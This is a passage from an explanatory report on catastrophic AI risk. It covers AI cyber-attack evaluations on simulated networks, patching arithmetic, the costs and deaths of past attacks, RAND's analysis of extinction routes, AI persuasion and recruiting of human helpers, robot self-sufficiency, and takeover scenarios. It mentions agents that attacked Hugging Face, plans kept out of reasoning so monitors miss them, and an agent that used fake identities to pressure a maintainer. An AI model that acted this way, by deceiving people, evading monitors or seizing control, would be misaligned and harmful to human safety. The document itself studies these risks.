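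Companies at least know how to improve monitoring. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it was tested on. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Such measures should catch agents that behave as these ones did, but they are less certain to catch agents that have learned to keep their plans out of their written reasoning. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that might be the last, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

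## How much damage AI could do through computer networks

An AI system can do serious damage through computer networks without a body, because breaking in, stealing data and shutting down machines all consist of sending commands, which agents can write themselves. If AI can cause severe harm without human help today, this is the most likely way. The amount of harm depends on how well agents can attack defended networks and how much society loses when networks fail. Researchers can test agents' attack skills directly, but the best evidence about society's losses comes from past attacks and accidents, most of which did not involve AI.

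### Attacks on simulated networks

To test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network for it to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking control of all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and may process up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

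In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Finishing is much harder than getting most of the way. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need about a 96% chance at each step to finish in three attempts out of ten.

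A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary computers in Cooling Tower's network.

AISI deliberately left a way through The Last Ones. Its next major test, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted route. The test network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved the test the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

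AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI gave them the goal but no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

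| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
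| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A true success rate of about 80% could still produce twelve successes in twelve runs, but the change from no successes to success in every run is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### How fast the skills are improving

AISI also calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%. The tasks are self-contained puzzles, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

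A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research found somewhat slower growth. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

The rapid growth is well established, but its exact doubling time is uncertain. AISI doesn't know whether the latest models have started a faster trend, partly because its tasks are too easy for them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models succeed too often to calculate a time horizon.

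### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the top level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it turned previously unknown flaws in a well-protected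 browser and operating system into working attacks.

A browser and an operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, so the published examples do not establish the first condition by themselves. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* strengthens the case, because the testing company found that Astra could also exploit unknown flaws in widely used database software and mobile devices. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second condition, at least in simulation. OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, since a Critical rating brings stricter safeguards and the company had delayed parts of Astra's release to strengthen them.

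The rating describes what a model can do to a system, not how much damage would follow. A working browser attack does no harm until a person or an AI agent uses it.

### What the simulations leave out

Nobody was defending these networks. The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no team to respond. AISI had also turned off the models' own safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation. AISI meant agents to break into the network's outer machines first, but a configuration mistake let them reach the protected internal systems directly, though without login details.

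Other omissions could make the test harder or easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations use. It also had no staff to trick and no neglected old machines, both of which real attackers rely on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. AISI regards the results as a minimum because it thinks more computing or better software around the model could improve them.

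*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested what happens when an AI model defends a network. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network of 13 machines and won with or without a defender. On a network of 15 machines that imitated military and critical infrastructure, it won without a defender but failed to take full control of any machine with one. A smaller model defended that network just as successfully. The comparison favors the defenders because the undefended attack lasted about 48 hours over four sessions, while each defended attack lasted less than seven hours. Still, the attacker had taken three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, so the defenders probably made a difference.

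Air and colleagues report that the median time to detect an intrusion is ten days. If so, an attack that takes 15 hours would be over long before most companies noticed it. But a good security team might easily catch an agent that has never had to avoid alarms.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, since it took place on a real company's servers.

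### Defenders have AI too

The most common reason for optimism is that defenders can use the same models as attackers. A software company can search its own code for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. It has the source code and can work openly, and each fix protects every customer who installs it. OpenAI also plans to give defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities while restricting access for everyone else. If models eventually find nearly all the serious flaws in a program, its users should be safer than before.

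However, finding a flaw does not fix the computers that have it. Suppose half of all organisations install a fix within $d$ days, half of the rest within the next $d$ days, and so on. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs. If they need $a$ days to turn that into a working attack, the share of organisations still exposed when the attack is ready is

$$2^{-a/d}$$

If $a$ and $d$ are both 30 days, half the organisations are exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and nothing else changes, 98% are exposed. The share returns to half only if defenders also cut their time to one day. Equally good AI for defenders therefore fully offsets the attackers' gain only if defenders can install fixes that quickly.

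Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, but many cannot. The energy industry, for example, still uses old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and some industrial equipment is hard to update at all. He advises taking offline any system that nobody can update or monitor, but this is much harder for a power station's controls than for an office printer.

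Computers can remain unpatched for months after a fix is released. NotPetya, a self-spreading Russian program, struck in 2017, more than three months after Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw it exploited. It also stole login details, so a single unpatched machine could infect others that had the fix. The share of unpatched machines can therefore understate the danger.

Installing fixes faster raises the risk that a faulty one will cause damage before anyone catches it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that installed itself automatically and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Organisations can avoid such accidents by testing updates first, but this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws that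 the updates fix.

Defenders may not keep their privileged access to the best models for long either. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, so models comparable to Astra will probably be available to anyone during 2027. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

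Attackers already use AI. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. Attackers probably have the advantage for now, because organisations replace old equipment more slowly than attackers adopt new models. Defenders could regain the advantage once most of the old flaws are gone.

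### What the worst attacks would cost

The White House estimated that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, including the cost of rebuilding companies' entire systems. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that Maersk could restore its network only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server that held an intact copy of essential data.

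NotPetya spread with the help of a hacking tool that had reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Few organisations could have produced such a tool in 2017, but Astra can now find unknown flaws in widely used software and write attacks on them. An agent of that ability could plausibly do billions of dollars of damage without human help if it had a way into the target networks and no effective safeguards stopped it. The damage would pass the $1 billion threshold in the Californian and New York laws if a court accepted enough of the loss as damage to property. Much of the cost of such attacks is lost business, which might not count as property damage.

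The CrowdStrike accident shows how much it costs when the same product fails at many organisations at once, even if nobody destroys anything. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but Parametrix, which analyses cyber risks for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

No cyberattack has come close to causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, OpenAI's higher threshold for severe harm, so estimates at that scale depend on invented scenarios. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined an attack on the power grid of the north-eastern United States that left 93 million people without electricity. They put the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023, they estimated that an attack on a major payments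 system would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions, which ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

The scenarios assume the attack works, so they are evidence about its consequences but not about whether anyone, human or AI, could carry it out. Lloyd's also sells insurance against cyberattacks, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Even so, $3.5 trillion is less than 1% of what the world produces in five years, and it is not an absurd estimate of what a long failure of payments could cost.

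An AI system might come closer to such losses than NotPetya did by attacking many different networks at once and adapting as defenders responded. Computing costs would not prevent this, since attempts on 10,000 networks at $168 each would total about $1.7 million. A weakness shared by many organisations would be more dangerous still. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the NSA called discoveries by leading AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information. If widely used encryption failed, banks and governments would be exposed at the same time. Attacks through networks alone could therefore cause economic harm in the hundreds of billions, but no test has shown that an agent could do this.

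### Deaths from hospital and power failures

Network attacks kill few people relative to how much they cost. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health researchers at the University of Minnesota, estimated in 2023 that such attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100.

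At that rate, an attack on hospitals with 5,000 such patients would cause about 50 extra deaths, and one on hospitals with 200,000 would cause about 2,000. A large attack could cause more deaths than this rate implies, because hospitals could not send patients to unaffected hospitals nearby.

Power cuts can also kill more than 50 people. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone. Deliberate attacks on power grids have done less harm. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually.

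A blackout would probably have to last weeks or months to kill thousands of people. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in Puerto Rico in the months after Hurricane Maria hit in September 2017. Some areas had no electricity for most of a year. The storm itself and the damage to roads and homes caused some of the deaths, so a blackout alone would have killed fewer people. An attacker who wanted to keep the power off that long would have to damage equipment, since engineers can restart undamaged equipment much sooner. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that this is possible in principle by wrecking a diesel generator with harmful commands.

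### From severe harm to catastrophe

Puerto Rico's extra deaths were about 0.09% of its population. The same share of humanity would be about 7 million people, roughly a hundredth of the 800 million deaths that forecasters count as a catastrophe. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from outside, and a world without electricity could not. William Graham, who chaired a US government commission on attacks that destroy electronics, told Congress in 2008 that a novel's figure of 90% of Americans dying within a year was in the right range. He was describing a country that had lost its power, transport and food supply all at once, and nobody has tested the figure.

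A network attack could cause that many deaths directly only if it kept the power off across several continents until food and water ran out. Power grids use different equipment, and many can run partly by hand. The attack would also cut off the AI system's own electricity unless it spared that supply. No test or past attack suggests that current agents could do this.

An agent could more easily kill many people by setting off something already dangerous. In 2017, hackers got into the system that is supposed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant before an explosion or a gas leak. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt, but a gas leak can kill thousands of people, as one did at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A disaster on that scale would pass OpenAI's threshold for severe harm but fall far short of a catastrophe.

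War could kill far more people. A government that mistook an AI system's attack for an enemy's might retaliate, and people who control nuclear weapons might use them if they received false information. Most of the deaths would then depend on decisions by people who did not know that an AI system had deceived them.

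## Routes to mass death and the people each would need

To kill hundreds of millions of people, an AI system would have to use something outside computer networks that can kill on that scale, such as nuclear weapons, a disease or the climate. People build, guard and operate nearly everything it would need. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether AI could cause human extinction by any of these routes.

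### How RAND tested the idea

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI system might use each route. They assumed that the system's goal was to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count disasters that left enough people to rebuild.

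That is a very high bar. A disease that killed 99.99% of the people it infected would leave 800,000 survivors out of 8 billion, even if everyone caught it, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If an attack reaches a share $r$ of a population $N$, and a share $f$ of the people it reaches die, the number of survivors is

$$S = N(1 - rf)$$

To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, the attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity. If just 1% of people stayed out of reach, 80 million would survive even if the attack killed everyone else. A catastrophe only requires $rf$ to exceed 0.1.

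The RAND team concluded that an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.

The system needs people while it prepares the attack, but has to manage without them once the attack succeeds.

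The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's findings on each route at length. The table lists these findings alongside the people each route now depends on.

| Route | RAND's finding on extinction | People it now depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause it | Leaders who order a launch and crews who carry it out |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but RAND could not determine how likely | Scientists, technicians and their suppliers |
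| Heating the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Miners, chemical workers and transport crews, probably for years |

The hypothesis held in the nuclear case but did not clearly hold in the other two. In Vermeer's summary, killing everyone would be very hard for AI, though not impossible. Citing the report as proof that AI could not cause extinction therefore overstates its findings.

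### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries already have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, with missiles, submarines and trained crews to deliver them. An AI system would lack the order to launch them. In the United States only the president can give that order, and military crews then authenticate it and carry it out. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither country can easily check that the other is complying.

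RAND considered three ways AI might get past these people. A government might give AI a part in its nuclear decisions, an AI system might deceive the people authorized to launch, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. According to The Sociable, AI could deceive them with false technical data or with messages that convince leaders an enemy is about to strike.

False data has reached nuclear commanders before. In November 1979, exercise data entered the live warning system of the North American Aerospace Defense Command and appeared to show a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked with radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

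In both cases, people had a second source of information or a good reason to doubt the first. An AI system would have to corrupt several independent sources so that they agreed, which is much harder than feeding false data into one. But unlike an accident, it would be trying to make the attack look convincing. Governments that use AI to summarise warning data for their leaders would also weaken one of the checks that worked in 1979, unless officers could still check the original readings.

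Even a successful deception would probably not cause human extinction. Vermeer explains that the world's warheads could not hit everyone directly or make all farmland radioactive, and that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

A nuclear war could be catastrophic without causing human extinction. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cool the climate enough for more than 5 billion people to starve. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a sixth of those deaths would be a catastrophe. RAND's most reassuring finding about extinction is therefore little reason to discount the risk of catastrophe. This route also needs the fewest new helpers, since a few deceived leaders could start such a war.

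### Engineered disease

A pathogen takes skilled work to make but can then spread by itself. The RAND team judged that people or AI could probably design pathogens with close to 100% lethality. To make them, an AI system would need human help or robots that can do many kinds of physical work. The main obstacle to extinction would come later, when communities isolated themselves and the AI system had to find another way to reach them.

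In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a large experiment to test whether AI models can help make up for a lack of laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

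Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped despite this result. Before the trial, the researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but the data fit either a modest benefit or none.

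The participants had roughly the role that unskilled recruits would have in an AI system's plan, doing the physical work with advice from the models. Seventy-three out of 77 failed, even though the researchers had provided the laboratory and the materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

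But an AI system in charge of the work would not have to wait for people to ask it the right questions. Two in five participants with AI never sent the models a picture to analyse, but a supervising system could have demanded one. It could also look for people who already had the skills. The models used in the trial are also now more than a year old. Most were in use by June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial.

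Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes two levels of ability in chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with a serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2.

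The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the policy used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now describes one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet.

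The company's verdicts have become less certain as its models have improved. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, in an independent review, points out that this verdict depends mostly on exercises in which people tried to get help from the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Such exercises are realistic, but they are too slow and laborious to repeat easily for every new model.

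Both levels measure how much a model helps people, so a model could reach CB-2 and still be unable to do physical lab work itself. An advance from one level to the next reduces the expertise an AI system's recruits would need, but the system would still need recruits.

Anyone making a virus would also need supplies. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues that AI already outperforms experts at some design tasks. But the researcher does not think AI can invent a virus from scratch, or that anyone can manufacture one without vital parts of the biology supply chain. Suppliers can therefore act as a check if they look at what their customers order.

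### Automated laboratories

Some laboratories already run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 small reactions for making a protein, Ginkgo's machines carried them out, and the model used each round of results to plan the next. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%. People still had to handle the materials and oversee the procedures.

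This is far from a laboratory that runs without people. The machines repeated a standard procedure with small amounts of liquid, whereas the tasks that most of the novices failed involved choosing materials, noticing when something had gone wrong and starting again. The company that owns such a laboratory also sees its customers' requests and can refuse them. But automation replaces some of the manual skill that the novices lacked, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models with access to such tools.

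### Heating the planet

RAND found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable, including the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. In Scientific American, Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

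This would be harder than the comparison with plastic makes it sound. Plastic production is one of the largest industries in the world because billions of customers pay for its products. An AI system would have to build an industry of similar size for a product with no customers. Unwitting helpers could do much of the work, but investors, tax inspectors and regulators would all have reason to ask who was buying the product.

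The gas itself would also be hard to hide. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues used data from air-monitoring stations to report unexpected emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions later fell. If an AI system stockpiled 300 million tonnes of a gas that scientists monitor as closely, a leak of one part in 20,000 would produce a signal of about the same size. Finding and stopping the Chinese emissions took several years, but building a stockpile this large would also take years.

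This route needs the most labour of the three, for the longest time, before it does any harm. It matters mainly because it shows that extinction is physically possible by means other than disease.

### Getting people to do the work

An AI system that can't do physical work itself could hire people to do it. Many people already work online for clients they have never met, and they need little persuasion to do an ordinary task at an ordinary wage, though persuasion matters more when the work is strange, risky or illegal.

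The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI changed people's minds more than any group of human persuaders did.

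| Human persuaders | Number | AI's advantage, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People who received many claims tended to be persuaded whether or not the claims were accurate.

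The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

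Doing weeks of suspicious work for a stranger is a much bigger commitment than giving away part of a small windfall. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas an AI system looking for recruits would first have to get people to listen. The effects faded, which would matter little for a single errand but a great deal for a plan that needed people's loyalty for months. An AI system might renew the effects by continuing to talk to its recruits, but nobody has tested this.

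An AI system's real advantage as a recruiter may be the number of people it can approach, but every approach carries a risk of exposure. Suppose that a share $a$ of the people it contacts agree to help, and a share $q$ report it to someone who acts. The average number of recruits it gains before the first such report is

$$\frac{a}{q}$$

If one in 100 people the system contacts agrees to help and one in 1,000 reports it, the system gets about ten recruits before someone reports it. Contacting more people gets it to ten faster, but only choosing people better or telling a more convincing story raises the number. In AISI's tests, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused, and another person publicly challenged the agent's code.

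Willing recruits may not be enough either. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members, tried biological attacks in the early 1990s, and they failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The sect had money, premises, committed members and years to prepare, yet it killed far fewer people than a catastrophe would. An AI system might, however, give its recruits better advice than the sect's leaders gave theirs.

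### Replacing people with machines

After human extinction, an AI would have no recruits left to maintain it. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, the METR researcher whose figures Karnofsky adapted, defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their machines, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out chips, mine the quartz for new ones and build the factories that turn it into silicon.

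Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* about when AI could stop needing humans. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

They disagree partly about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their control software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but still had not spread everywhere.

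Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, and she says companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they make 10,000 this year and double production annually, they will have built about 10 million in ten years and 80 million in 13. Ten years of doubling could therefore be enough if the robots lasted and could do the work. Lee describes a scale-up to between 100 million and a billion robots, which would take 10 to 20 years and could not start until a good prototype existed.

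Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what those workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of work, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could relearn the rest by trial and error.

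AI Impacts makes the related argument that a system could not be confident of rebuilding its supply chain without first testing its ability to do so, and that acting without such tests would put its future at risk. People would notice these tests, which would involve running mines, power stations and chip factories without human workers.

One answer is that a surviving system would not need a chip industry at first. Hundreds of millions of processors and solar panels already exist, and robots could collect them and repair one another while the system gradually learned to make new parts. Sceptics reply that the robots and panels would fail within weeks or months without the industries that make spare parts. A few durable robots that could mend each other with scavenged parts might be enough to start with, but nobody has built robots that can do this.

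Cotra also considers a path without robots, in which AI systems much smarter than people develop microscopic machines that copy themselves like bacteria. She thinks it is hard to be confident that this is very improbable. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

Ordinary robots may become dangerous well before AI could do without people. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for a hostile AI system. They might be able to hurt people or seize a building but not run a power station. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a "robot insurgency". The scenario assumed that AI already controlled robots, drones and some water and power supplies, so it is useful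 for planning a response but gives no evidence about how likely such an event is.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of these dangers, objects that RAND tested the wrong kind of attack. RAND asked whether an AI system could kill everyone by one of three methods. The Observatory sees no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to those methods or begin by killing everyone. Those who seize power usually use enough force to make further resistance look hopeless. Once an AI system had permanent control, it could take as long as it liked to eliminate people, by whatever means it chose.

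The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of a population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender. If taking control requires so few deaths, calculations about 99.99% lethality are irrelevant.

One fair reply is that this changes the question, since RAND deliberately considered only methods that could cause extinction and did not claim that anything less would be harmless. Another is that the Observatory describes no concrete way for an AI system to take control, so its scenario is harder to test than any of RAND's. Even so, a study of whether AI could cause extinction has a serious gap if it omits the possibility that an AI system takes control first.

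Another weakness of the Dutch example is that it leaves out the labour a conquest takes. It shows that few people may have to die before a country gives up, but not that the conqueror needs few helpers. Germany had an army in the Netherlands, and Dutch officials, police and railway workers kept the country running under the occupation. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that they expected to leave most of them alive, and other countries' armies eventually drove that enemy out. An AI system would have no soldiers unless it had robots or human followers.

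The occupiers then murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, relying on Dutch population records, police and trains. This supports the Observatory's other claim, that control makes killing easier. A hostile AI system might make the people living under it cooperate in the same way, by threatening their families and giving them no clear view of where their work was leading.

An AI system in charge of a country could also ease the conflict between RAND's requirements by keeping its maintainers working until it had machines to replace them. It would still have to become self-sufficient before the last people died, so if Lee is right to doubt robots, extinction would take longer in this scenario, but the takeover could still happen.

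Passive loss of control could also end in extinction. One respondent to a survey by Imagining the Digital Future expects that AI could disempower people and drive them to extinction, either quickly through a rogue system or gradually. The respondent thinks this could be more likely than not.

The more of the work machines can do, the fewer people a hostile system would have to control. Cotra and Lee both think tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee expects the number to stay far above a few thousand for a long time, because the last 1% of many jobs, such as repairing a cable in a crawl space or clearing a fault at a mine in Chile, has to be done on site. Cotra can imagine it falling to thousands of people who wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI system through earpieces. At that point, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors would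 be enough. She can only guess at the number for now, so she wants researchers to count the people AI depends on and track the number as it falls.

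## How a probability is put on something that has never happened

RAND's researchers could not determine how likely AI is to cause human extinction with an engineered disease. Such an event has never happened, so any estimate of its probability has to rely on something else, such as the record of related events or a judgement about each step that would lead to it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method.

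### Base rates

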